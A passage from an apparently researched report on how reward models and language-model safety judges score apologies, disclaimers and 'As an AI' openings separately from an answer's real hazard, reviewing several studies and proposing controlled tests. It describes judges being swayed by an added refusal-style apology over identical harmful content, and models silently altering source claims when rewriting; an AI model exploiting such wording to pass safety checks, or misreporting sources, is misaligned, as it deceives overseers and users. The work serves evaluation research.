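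An edit can pass all four checks and still change the hazard. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to sneak into a sold-out concert and the original answer is a bare refusal. The rewriter had to add a description of common mistakes that lead to discovery. The rewrite keeps the refusal, then lists what tends to get people caught, including nervous behaviour and mismatched identification. It contains the feature, the edit is short and anyone could say what changed, but the user now has some advice on not getting caught. The checks can show that the rewriter did what the tester asked, but not that the requested change left the hazard the same.

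### What token overlap misses

*DynaCF* edits responses with fixed rules instead of a language model. For chat and safety answers, the rules strip formatting, shorten answers that are much longer than the rejected one, neutralise confident or template-like phrases, and delete repetition and filler. The program then discards any edit that is empty, is identical to the original, or shares too few tokens (words or pieces of words) with it. The minimum overlap is 55% for chat and safety, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number.

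These rules catch edits that mangle an answer, but they are a weak test of whether the edited answer is as hazardous as the original. Deleting "no" from the 28-word paracetamol answer above changes its advice to "take more than eight tablets in 24 hours". This edit keeps all the numbers and 27 of the 28 words, an overlap of 96% if words are counted as tokens, which would pass even the limit for mathematics. Changing "eight" to "eighteen" would also keep 27 words, and the number rule wouldn't catch it because *DynaCF* doesn't apply that rule to safety answers.

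A harmless paraphrase can fail the same test. "Adults can have 500 mg to 1 g every four hours, up to 4 g a day from all medicines combined" gives the same dose and limit as the original but shares only four words with it ("500", "mg", "four" and "hours").

The rules for code also keep warnings when they strip out comments. The rules for safety answers have no such exception, so a warning could be deleted as filler or repetition. The paper acknowledges that its edits may occasionally alter useful information. When no edit passes the checks, *DynaCF* sets the example's measured sensitivity to zero and trains on that example at full weight. This default is sensible in training, but in an audit it would count an untested answer as evidence that the signal has no effect.

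### Rewriters that correct the answer

A language model may also alter hazardous text because it is hazardous. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one and conflicted with them in the other. On safety topics, GPT-4o's summary of the conflicting document stated the opposite of the source, without warning, 14.5% of the time. GPT-4o also did the rewriting for RATE. Asking for a near-verbatim copy of a document's conclusion doesn't reliably help. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still 45.4 percentage points less faithful to conflicting claims than to agreeing ones.

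The rates for summarising may not carry over to editing, especially when a prompt like Wang and colleagues' explicitly tells the rewriter to preserve harmful content. But a rewriter asked to add a disclaimer to "four tablets every four hours" may also correct the dose without saying so, which would undermine a test of signals.

In the invented scores used earlier, the overdose answer gets 1.0 without a signal and 1.8 with one, and the correct-dose answer with a signal gets 2.2. If the rewriter corrects the dose while adding the signal, the apparent signal effect is 1.2 instead of 0.8. If this happens in one edit out of seven, the average effect rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. The error is small, but it always raises the estimate, so testing more answers won't shrink it. Rewriting twice doesn't recover the true figure, because both rewrites of such an answer would probably have the correct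 dose. Their scores would then differ by 0.2, which is the signal effect for a safe answer.

The opposite failure also occurs: an editor asked to make an answer safe may only append a note calling it a fictional scenario.

### When templated and natural pairs disagree

Even an edit with no side effects can produce text that no assistant would write, and this may change the result. Zahraei and colleagues had this problem when they tested whether the reward model for Tulu 3, an openly released assistant, favours answers that report a source accurately.

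The researchers first built answers from fixed templates to hold length, register and fluency constant. For each of the 940 items, they wrote one faithful and one unfaithful answer in each of two formats, a reply to a question and a summary, which made 1,880 pairs. The reward model scored the faithful answer higher in 78.6% of the pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on subjective topics.

The researchers then repeated the test with answers that models had written, taking the faithful and the unfaithful answer in each pair from the same model. On safety topics, they no longer found the clear preference for faithful answers that they had seen with the templates. The faithful answers scored 0.071 lower on average (p = 0.49), or 0.136 lower when compared within a training step (p = 0.12). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so these pairs don't show that the reward model prefers unfaithful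 answers either.

The researchers' explanation is that model-written unfaithful answers are fluent, well-structured corrections, which the reward model scores highly for their quality, while the templated ones are cruder. This is plausible, but it also casts some doubt on the templates. If the unfaithful templates were cruder than their faithful partners, the templates did not hold quality constant, and part of the 78.6% may be a preference for better writing. The natural pairs have the usual weakness of comparisons between existing answers. I would not trust either figure as a clean estimate of how the reward model scores faithfulness.

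Testers can add a disclaimer by pasting it into an answer or by having a model rewrite the answer to include it. Pasting isolates the effect of the phrase better, but the disclaimer looks like a template. Rewriting produces more natural text, which is closer to what a scorer will be given in use. Testers can run both methods on the same answers. If the two estimates differ, testers should read the pairs to find out why and publish both numbers.

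### Controls

Suppose the starting answer gives the paracetamol dose and interval but no daily maximum. A tester can add one of these sentences at the same place each time:

| Added sentence | What it is |
|---|---|
| "I am not a doctor." | The safety signal |
| "I have no medical training." | The same signal in other words |
| "This answer is about paracetamol." | Neutral filler of the same length |
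| "Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | Protective information |
| "Take no more than eighteen tablets in 24 hours." | A dangerous limit that looks protective |

The filler works like a placebo. Any added sentence makes the answer longer and moves the rest of the text, and some scorers reward length. If the disclaimer raises the score by 0.5 and the filler raises it by 0.2, only 0.3 comes from the disclaimer's content. Filler can also mislead, because a pointless sentence may lower the score and make the disclaimer look better than it is. Using several fillers and also reporting the uncorrected effect makes this problem visible. The protective sentence is nine words long, so it needs its own, longer filler.

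The control for a rewrite is the equally large paraphrase described earlier. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate one for every combination of medical case and edit. They could match a one-word edit exactly, but matching paraphrases were hard to write for two edits that made a case description sound uncertain or colourful. Those edits typically changed more than half as many tokens as the original contained. A paraphrase that changes too little text makes the edit's effect look larger than it is, which is a reason to keep edits short.

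Testers need several wordings of a disclaimer because one phrase can't represent them all. Suppose five wordings raise the score by 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0. Their average is 0.3, but a tester who tried only the strongest would report an effect three times as large. Testing that phrase on thousands more answers would make the estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't represent disclaimers in general.

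Protective information needs its own arm because a scorer ought to reward it. If "I am not a doctor" raises the score as much as the correct daily maximum does, the scorer is probably responding to cautious wording in general. The false limit of eighteen tablets makes the test stricter because it differs from the correct limit by one word, so a scorer that scores both sentences equally is not using the number.

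The last control is a blind check by an expert, here a pharmacist, because none of the automatic checks measures hazard. The pharmacist should see the versions one at a time, in random order and with the signals hidden, since an apology may sway experts too. For each version, the pharmacist records the most a reader could take in 24 hours while following it and the specific warnings it gives. The tester then compares the notes for the two versions of each answer. If 100 randomly chosen pairs show no change, the true rate of changed hazard is probably below 3%, the upper end of a 95% interval. If each change moved the score by a full point, the average signal effect would be off by at most about 0.03.

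Pairs that fail should be edited again. Dropping them would change which answers the average covers, and if rewriters mostly tamper with the most dangerous answers, the test would lose those answers.

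## Tests on reward models

Researchers have tested whether reward models favour long answers, lists, jargon, flattery and many other features. Few of these tests involve safety signals. The closest ones come from a search that began without a list of suspected biases and found a few cautious phrases.

### A search for unwanted preferences

Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available reward model that led RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, at the time. They chose 20 topics, from Python debugging to medical advice, and had language models write user prompts for each. The search then ran in rounds:

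1. Six language models, most of them small, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features that might explain the differences. Its instructions don't mention reward-model bias, because the researchers didn't want it to repeat biases it had read about.
3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to a batch of answers. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable language model, picks the better one.
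4. The program keeps the features that gain the most from the reward model and the least approval from Claude. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing starts again. Over five rounds, the search tries 320 features per topic.

A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but Claude prefers the version with it less than half the time.

The variations can lead far from the first idea, to a feature that almost nobody would have thought to test. On prompts that asked for political opinions, one early proposal was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the score by 0.40. Repeating words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing between words raised it by 0.91, and the search ended with three spaces between all words.

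The researchers retested the finalists on fresh prompts with three rewriters. They then manually removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 candidates from seven topics, which they tested on another set of unseen prompts. Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and Claude. The unseen prompts matter because a search that selects for large effects will also select effects that were large by chance.

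Three of the ten resemble safety signals, and a fourth makes an answer more hazardous. The table gives the average change in score for each rewriter (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). The last column shows what tripling the spaces did on the same topic.

| Text added | Topic | Change in score | Claude preferred it | Triple spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening: "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | Political opinions | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 36–41% | +1.39 |
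| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 17–26% | +2.37 |
| Short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | Help with unethical behaviour | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 12–33% | +0.59 |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Help with unethical behaviour | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 21–57% | +0.59 |

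The "As an AI" opening is the purest safety signal of the three. Its result is reliable because all three rewriters produce nearly the same figure, with 95% intervals of about ±0.3. Claude has a fairly mild preference against the opening.

The mental health suggestion has the largest effect. Skywork's model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so a gap of 2.8 points means a predicted 94% chance that a rater prefers the answer with the suggestion. It is debatable whether the suggestion is only a signal. It is conditional, which can make such advice protective, but the same wording could be added to an answer on an unrelated topic, such as mortgages. The people in these prompts wanted someone to confirm that contrails are chemtrails or that Tupac is alive, and most of them probably weren't in distress.

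The checklist is the weakest case. With Grok's edits the effect was 0.58 ± 0.76, so it could be zero, and the checklist passes only because the researchers required the effect to hold for just two of the three rewriters. The checklist also adds real instructions, although someone who has just asked how to cheat in an exam seems unlikely to use them.

### A placebo made of spaces

The triple spaces work as a rough placebo because they add no words. On the political prompts, they raised the score as much as the "As an AI" opening did, so the opening's 1.3-point gain alone does not show that the reward model favors a show of neutrality. On the conspiracy prompts, the spaces raised the score by 2.37 points, so less than half a point of the gain from the mental health suggestion can be attributed to the suggestion itself.

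This is a strange control. Nobody knows why the spaces raise the reward model's score, and on requests for workplace emails they lowered it by 3.68. A sentence of neutral filler would be a better comparison, but Wang and colleagues didn't test one. It would help here because many of the original answers were bare refusals, which an added suggestion can make much longer. In one example, the rewriter lengthened "I can't help with that" from 5 words to 18 by adding the mental health suggestion, despite being told to keep the length about the same.

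The last row of the table is more worrying than the others. For the same kind of prompt, the reward model gave an average of 1.5 points for a checklist on reporting misconduct and 1.2 for hints on how people get caught, with wide intervals around both. The checklist discourages the behaviour, but the hints could help the user get away with it. Perhaps the reward model gives a higher score to a short refusal when any relevant material is added. Deleting the hints would lower the average score, so the hazard effect has the wrong sign for this edit.

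For prompts about events that never took place, Wang and colleagues wrote one extra feature by hand, which was the presence of specific false details about the event. Adding these details also raised the score, by 2.52 (± 0.51), but Claude preferred the version with them in only 16% of comparisons.

### What the search would miss

Claude stands in for human judgment here. Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little if the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print examples so that readers can check. They are surely right about triple spaces, since Claude preferred them about 2% of the time and no reader would disagree. It's less clear for the mental health suggestion, which some people might find kind and others patronising.

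The larger problem is that the search discards any feature that both models prefer. Ending an answer to a Python question with "Hope this helps!" raised the score by about 0.9 with every rewriter, one of the most consistent effects in the study. Claude showed no preference for or against the phrase, so it did not count as a bias. If Claude preferred answers with apologies, an apology could add three points to every score and the search would still not report it. The signal effect avoids this problem because measuring it requires only the reward model. A judge, human or otherwise, is needed only to decide whether the reward is deserved.

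None of the 17 candidates is an apology or comes from the medical topic, but this is very little evidence of how the reward model scores "I am not a doctor". The phrase may not affect the score, Claude may rate it favorably, or the search may never have proposed it. In a check with planted biases, the first step of the search worked best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share did not, so it would probably miss a disclaimer that nearly every medical answer contains.

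A preference in a reward model does not necessarily spread to the assistant trained on it. Wang and colleagues note that some of the features they studied are very far from what an assistant would normally write, so they might never appear during training. This is reassuring about triple spaces but not about disclaimers, because assistants already write disclaimers often, which gives reinforcement learning plenty of examples to reinforce.

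### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features in advance: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then made pairs from its answers using RATE's double rewrites. They also asked people about the same pairs.

The researchers tested four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three language-model judges. Three people compared the answers in each pair, and the majority decided. Paid crowdworkers made the comparisons for four of the features. The researchers made them for vagueness, because most of those questions came from research on language processing and required expertise.

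Skew is the share of pairs in which a model chooses the version with more of a given feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the human majority, and it averaged 39.4% across all the features.

The reward models' results vary greatly by feature. The models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure just as much, and the two disagreed in only about one pair in eight. The models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the vaguer answer in about 61%. For both jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs.

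For jargon, that is about what chance would produce. If the reward models' choices had nothing to do with people's, the expected disagreement would be

0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + 0.209 × (1 − 0.475) = 0.49

So the reward models' main problem with jargon is failing to predict when people will object to it, rather than favoring it too much. Flattery shows a similar problem. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. A scorer can have the same average preference for a signal as people do and still reward it in the wrong answers.

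Some of this disagreement comes from noise in the human votes. After the researchers dropped ties and three-way splits, agreement among the annotators ranged from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness, so even a perfect model would disagree with some close majority votes.

To find where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the Skywork preference collection, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one of two answers was structured, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that training may amplify slight imbalances in the data. This is plausible for structure but less so for jargon, where training would have to greatly amplify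 an imbalance of 54 to 46. A correlation also can't show what the models would have learned from balanced data.

### Is vagueness a kind of caveat?

Of the five features, vagueness looks most like a safety signal. A vague answer about exercise says that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while a specific one says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation. The vague answer would fit almost any question about health, just as "please be careful with any medication" would fit any question about medicines. Vague claims and caveats like this are both hard to prove wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague claims less for this reason, and the same could be true of caveats.

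But adding a caveat leaves the rest of an answer unchanged, while making the answer vague removes information. A vague answer to the toothache question might say that adults should take paracetamol at regular intervals and within recommended limits. Without the dose, the interval and the daily maximum, it differs from the specific answer in both hazard and usefulness. The instructions for the specific version also told GPT-4o to go deeper into one aspect of the topic. People were therefore comparing answers with different information, and their preference for the specific one doesn't show how they would react to "I am not a doctor" below an unchanged dose.

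The vagueness result does matter for measuring safety gains, though. If an assistant replaces specific doses with generalities, its answers contain less usable content, which makes them less hazardous but also less useful. A reward model that favours vague answers would encourage this, and adding and deleting disclaimers would not reveal that preference.

### A penalty for quoting offensive language

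Reward models can also give an answer a low score for its wording even when the content is what the reader needs. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) studies explanations of why a social media post is offensive. A good explanation often has to name the stereotype the post relies on. One example is a joke that dark humour is like a job because not everyone gets it, which makes no sense as a racist joke until someone spells out the stereotype about race and unemployment.

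Four language models each explained 30,899 posts three times, producing 370,788 explanations. People had already annotated the posts. For the first explanation, the model received only the post. For the second, it also received the annotators' judgment of whether the post was offensive. For the third, it received the targeted group and the stereotype as well.

On a sample of 200 posts, annotators ranked the three explanations by how faithfully they explained the post. They tended to slightly prefer the ones written with more information. For offensive posts, they ranked the stereotype-informed explanation above the one based on the offensiveness label in 59% of cases. Two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, did so in 28% and 23% of pairs. Both usually gave their highest scores to explanations written with the offensiveness label but not the stereotype.

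The likely reason is the explanations' language. The two models' scores rose with how inoffensive an automatic detector rated an explanation (correlations of up to 0.45 for ArmoRM and 0.37 for URM) and fell with its negative sentiment (−0.40 and −0.43). Vecchi and colleagues also report that sanitised explanations received 37% higher rewards on average. That figure is hard to interpret because rewards have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentage.

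A disclaimer raises an answer's score without making the answer less hazardous, and a quoted stereotype may lower the score of an answer that does no more harm than a polite one. In both cases, the score depends on words that often accompany safety or danger. Reward models could also penalize protective information. For example, a model that gives lower scores to alarming sentences might prefer an answer about paracetamol that omits the warning "Too much can damage the liver." Nobody seems to have tested this.

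The study is weaker evidence than a counterfactual test, because the three explanations of a post differ in more than their wording. An explanation based on a stereotype may also be longer, more speculative or wrong about the joke. A better-controlled test would keep one explanation and change only whether it quotes the stereotype or alludes to it.

Vecchi and colleagues also built a replacement, HARM, which learns new weights for the separate attributes that ArmoRM scores, such as coherence and complexity. HARM prefers the stereotype-informed explanation to the label-based one in 79% of pairs. But they trained it on the assumption that more information always makes a better explanation of an offensive post, and people agreed with that ordering only 59% of the time, so the rule HARM learned only partly matches what people prefer.

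### Retraining as a test

If a reward model relies on a signal because of its training data, changing the data should change the signal effect. Retraining on the changed data is therefore a possible repair and also a way to test the explanation, but the test requires measuring the signal effect before and after. Most published results are benchmark scores instead.

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured both. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and kept the other answer as the winner. They then fine-tuned the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new examples per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

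| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The retrained models chose the magnified version less often for every feature, though the change for structure and sycophancy could be zero. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. Average scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, barely changed, so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown that a 30-point preference for vagueness had disappeared.

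The method trains the reward model to mark the feature down instead of ignoring it, because the answer with the feature loses in every new pair. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the slightly worse results on structure and sycophancy to this overcorrection, since the original models favored those features no more than people did. Applying the method to disclaimers would produce a reward model that penalizes them. If the rewriter had also added daily maximums, the reward model would penalize those too. Ties between an answer with the signal and the same answer without it, like those in the experiment with blue diamonds, avoid this because neither version wins.

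### Crome

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of example. Its method, Crome, first asks a language model which attributes actually make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance. A language model then rewrites answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time, and the reward model is trained on these pairs to prefer the better version. This should strengthen what this report calls the hazard effect, provided that the language model lists content safety among the attributes.

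The other half of the method uses ties. The researchers put two answers under an unrelated question. For example, two replies about toothache, one apologetic and one plain, might appear below a question about changing a tyre. Neither helps with the tyre, so the pair is a tie, and the reward model learns not to reward the remaining differences between them. The researchers don't have to list those differences beforehand, which is an advantage because a search can turn up something as odd as triple spaces.

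The lesson may not carry over to the original question. A reward model could learn to score all irrelevant answers alike and still reward apologies in answers to questions about toothache. The language model's list of good attributes is another weak point. If it includes "appropriate caution", Crome will train the reward model to reward wording that a developer may want it to ignore.

Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy gains on RewardBench of up to 13.18% for safety and 7.19% for reasoning. They also report better results on a safety test where the reward model picks the best of many answers, and better robustness on reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model stays consistent when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. The reWordBench gain is the most relevant because it concerns sensitivity to wording. But a reward model can score paraphrases consistently and still add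 half a point for every disclaimer, as long as it adds the same amount however the disclaimer is phrased.

The safety gain on RewardBench is harder to interpret than its size suggests. Vecchi and colleagues point out that the benchmark draws on datasets in which the preferred answer is a refusal and the rejected one is harmful. A reward model could therefore improve its score just by rating refusals more highly, as it could on the harmful prompts in RM-Bench.

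### DynaCF

*DynaCF* leaves the training pairs as they are and changes how much each one counts. During training, it compares the winner's lead over the loser before and after rule-based edits to the winner's formatting, length, verbosity and tone. From this it computes

sensitivity = average absolute change in the lead + penalty × share of edited versions that score below the loser

weight = 1 − sensitivity, but never less than 0.1

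Suppose the reward model scores an apologetic safe answer above a plain unsafe one, and neutralising the safe answer's tone cuts its lead by 0.4 but leaves it ahead. The pair then gets 0.6 times the weight of an ordinary pair. This reduces how much the reward model learns from pairs it currently ranks correctly because of style, including anything they could have taught it about content.

The experiments used two sizes of the language model Qwen3. These are the accuracies on the safety parts of three benchmarks, in percent:

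| Benchmark | 4B, standard training | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, standard training | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 80.5 | 88.7 | 90.2 | 91.3 |
| RewardBench | 78.7 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 84.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 81.8 |

All six comparisons favour DynaCF, and the smaller model gains more. The paper gives no intervals for these figures. The combined RM-Bench score doesn't show whether the gain came from the harmful prompts or from those that only sound harmful.

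One of the paper's own checks suggests that less reliance on safety wording doesn't fully explain the gain. With the general editing rules alone, the 4B model scored 84.9% on the safety part of RM-Bench. Adding separate rules for mathematics and code raised this to 88.7%, even though safety examples never use those rules and their edits stayed the same. Nearly half of the 8.2-point gain therefore came from changes in how the model learned from other kinds of answer.

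More direct evidence comes from editing an answer's surface. These edits changed the lead less after training with DynaCF than after standard training, and fewer edited winners scored below the loser. Both results are consistent with less reliance on style, but each has another possible explanation. If the new model's scores are closer together overall, every change will be smaller. And the formula counts an edited answer as a reversal whenever it scores below the loser, even if the unedited answer did too, so a model that ranks more pairs correctly will have fewer reversals. Comparing the change in the lead with the size of a typical lead would settle the first point, and counting only the pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edit would settle the second.

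The edits in *DynaCF* don't isolate safety signals either. Its tone rules may catch some stock caveats, but it has no category for apologies or disclaimers. A reward model could therefore become much less sensitive to headings and filler without becoming less sensitive to "I'm sorry".

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured the signal effect of apologies and disclaimers across several reward models. Wang and colleagues tested the closest signals, an "As an AI" opening and a mental health suggestion, but they used only one reward model and did not test an apology or a medical disclaimer. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, but no safety signals. All four were trained on the same collection of preference data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among models trained on different data.

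The hazard effect has not been measured either, so it is unknown whether the 1.3 points for "As an AI" are enough to make an answer recommending an overdose score higher than one recommending the correct dose. No one has compared a disclaimer with a sentence of protective information at the same place in the same answer.

Reward models are free to download and quick to run, so most of the work in these tests would be writing the four versions of each answer and having an expert check them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant have measured the effect of apologies on language-model judges, but their results can't be assumed to hold for reward models. A judge follows written instructions about what counts as safe, while a reward model has only the comparisons it was trained on.

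## Tests on language models used as safety judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested how an apology affects the verdicts of 11 language-model judges. They used 2,303 pairs of answers to 576 prompts and asked each judge which answer was safer, with "tie" as a third option.

Specialist annotators wrote the prompts, and five assistants wrote the answers. Half of the pairs concern child sexual abuse material. The rest cover sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm, and no category covers ordinary medical advice. The judges had to give their verdicts without explaining them.

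### An answer against its own copy

In the first test, the judge compares an answer with a copy that begins with an apology. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. One version supplies the tweets, and the other says "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" before supplying the same tweets. The versions are equally hazardous, so the right verdict is a tie.

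The test's score is a net win rate, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy wins minus the share it loses. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so a preference for whichever answer comes first cancels out. A score of 100 means the apologetic copy always wins. A score of zero can mean that the judge always calls a tie or that it picks each copy equally often, and the researchers count both as unbiased.

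| Judge | Net win rate of the apology | Shift in an assistant's win rate (points) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | 68% |
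| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 97 (the paper's abstract gives "up to 98%") means it chose that copy in at least 97% of comparisons. Command R Plus called nearly every pair a tie, while the smaller Command R strongly preferred the copy without the apology.

Extra length doesn't explain the preference. The researchers also tested adding a closing sentence, "Is there anything else I can help you with?", and GPT-4 Turbo's net win rate for this addition was −14.

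### When only one assistant apologises

The second test resembles how developers use judges. Each pair contains answers from two different assistants, and the judge's verdicts determine each assistant's win rate. The researchers then add the apology to every answer from one assistant and ask the judge again. They do the same for the other assistant and average the two changes in win rate.

The largest shift was 15 points, again from GPT-4 Turbo. Nine judges moved by more than 2 points, the researchers' threshold for significant sensitivity. Random variation was much smaller, as no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points between runs. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts when it judged identical inputs again, but those changes mostly cancelled out.

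The shifts are smaller than the scores in the first test because real answers differ in content. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 points for an apology. When two copies of an answer differ only in the apology, the copy with the apology always wins, and the net win rate is 100. Now take 100 pairs of answers from assistants A and B, where A is ahead in 50, behind by less than 0.5 points in 10, and behind by more than 0.5 points in 40. Adding an apology to all of A's answers changes only the 10 close losses, so the same bias that scored 100 in the first test raises A's win rate by 10 points, from 50% to 60%.

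The shift therefore depends on how many pairs are close. Two successive versions of one assistant may well give more similar answers than the five different assistants in this study, in which case an apology would change the outcome of more comparisons. But the test creates an extreme difference by adding an apology to all of one assistant's answers and none of the other's. If one assistant apologised in 60% of its answers and the other in 40%, and every apology had the same effect, GPT-4 Turbo's shift would be about 3 points.

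A model's result on the first test also poorly predicts its result on the second. Llama 3 70B preferred the apologetic copy more strongly than Llama 3 8B did, but its win rates shifted half as much. Mistral Large scored 39 on the first test, and its win rates hardly changed in the second.

### Sources, closing offers, length and order

The other four changes had less consistent effects. The table gives the range across the 11 judges. For order, a positive figure means the judge favours the first answer.

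| Change | Net win rate against a copy | Shift in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake authoritative source | −48 to 2 | −8 to 0 |
| Closing offer of help | −17 to 10 | −1 to 2 |
| Longer wording, same meaning | −25 to 8 | −2 to 0 |
| Order of the answers | −36 to 64 | −29 to 18 |

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not determine why judges preferred answers without the fake source. The judges may have been partly right. The added text claims that Wikipedia and academic research support the answer, which makes misinformation more convincing, so "tie" may not be the correct verdict in this test.

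The small effect of length surprised the researchers, since earlier work had found that judges favour longer answers. They suggest that the longer answers in that work were often also better. Their instructions to the judges may also have reduced the effect, because one of the two worked examples pairs an answer with a wordier version of itself and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict. The judges got no such example with an apology. Command R wrote the longer versions, which may have affected its verdicts and those of Command R Plus.

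Answer order had the largest effect on win rates, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, but developers can easily correct for it by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. There is no equivalent fix for apologies, because an apology stays with its answer when the answers switch places.

### An apology that claims to refuse

One objection to the main result is that the added sentence both apologizes and says that the chatbot "cannot respond to this", so a judge might take the whole answer for a refusal and overlook what follows. That would be a serious error, but a developer could learn little from it about how judges treat "I'm sorry you're in pain" or "I am not a doctor", which don't claim to refuse anything.

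The first test limits how much this can explain for GPT-4 Turbo. Given the prompts, some of the original answers were very probably refusals. In those cases both versions refuse, so mistaking the added apology for a refusal gives the judge no reason to prefer either. Yet GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy in at least 97% of comparisons. If 20% of the original answers were refusals, it must have chosen the apologetic copy for at least 85% of them. The paper doesn't report the actual share of refusals, but splitting the results by whether the original answer refused would be an easy check.

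The win-rate test can't resolve the question because it uses the same sentence. It shows only that the sentence changes the outcome of a realistic comparison. A better test would compare the sentence with a disclaimer that doesn't claim to refuse.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested both kinds of wording, but not on pairs. They took 300 harmful replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of successful and failed attempts to get harmful answers from language models. They added fixed text before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. One opening was a disclaimer that the material is educational and that acting on it would be illegal and unethical. Another declined the request and then introduced the reply as hypothetical.

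Each judge labelled one reply at a time. The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" when the opening was present. The last column shows how often the judge's verdicts differed over three runs on the same text.

| Judge | Disclaimer | Refusal sentence | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 2.8% | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, content-only instructions | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
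| Llama Guard 4 | 2.2% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.7% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The GPT-4o mini row is useful because the model was also in the earlier tests, where it scored 76 for the apology. Under general instructions, the refusal sentence changed seven times as many of its verdicts as the disclaimer did. The disclaimer's 2.8% is about eight replies, too few to establish that it makes the judge more lenient. So the objection looks at least partly right, and the claim to refuse probably accounts for much of the apology's effect on this judge.

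Disclaimers could still affect comparisons. The replies were mostly clear cases, and the judges called nearly all of them unsafe. A disclaimer could make such a reply look somewhat safer to the judge without changing the verdict, but when the judge compares two copies, even a slight preference decides the outcome. The refusal text also combines a refusal with a hypothetical framing, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test the two separately. Testing disclaimers would require rerunning the first test with "I am not a doctor" in place of the apology.

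In the study's reported results, the refusal sentence never fooled the simplest judge, a program that marks a reply safe if it contains phrases such as "I'm sorry". This is puzzling because the sentence contains that phrase and should have fooled the program every time. The discrepancy doesn't affect the rows above, but it is worth checking before reusing the released code.

### Signals that count against an answer

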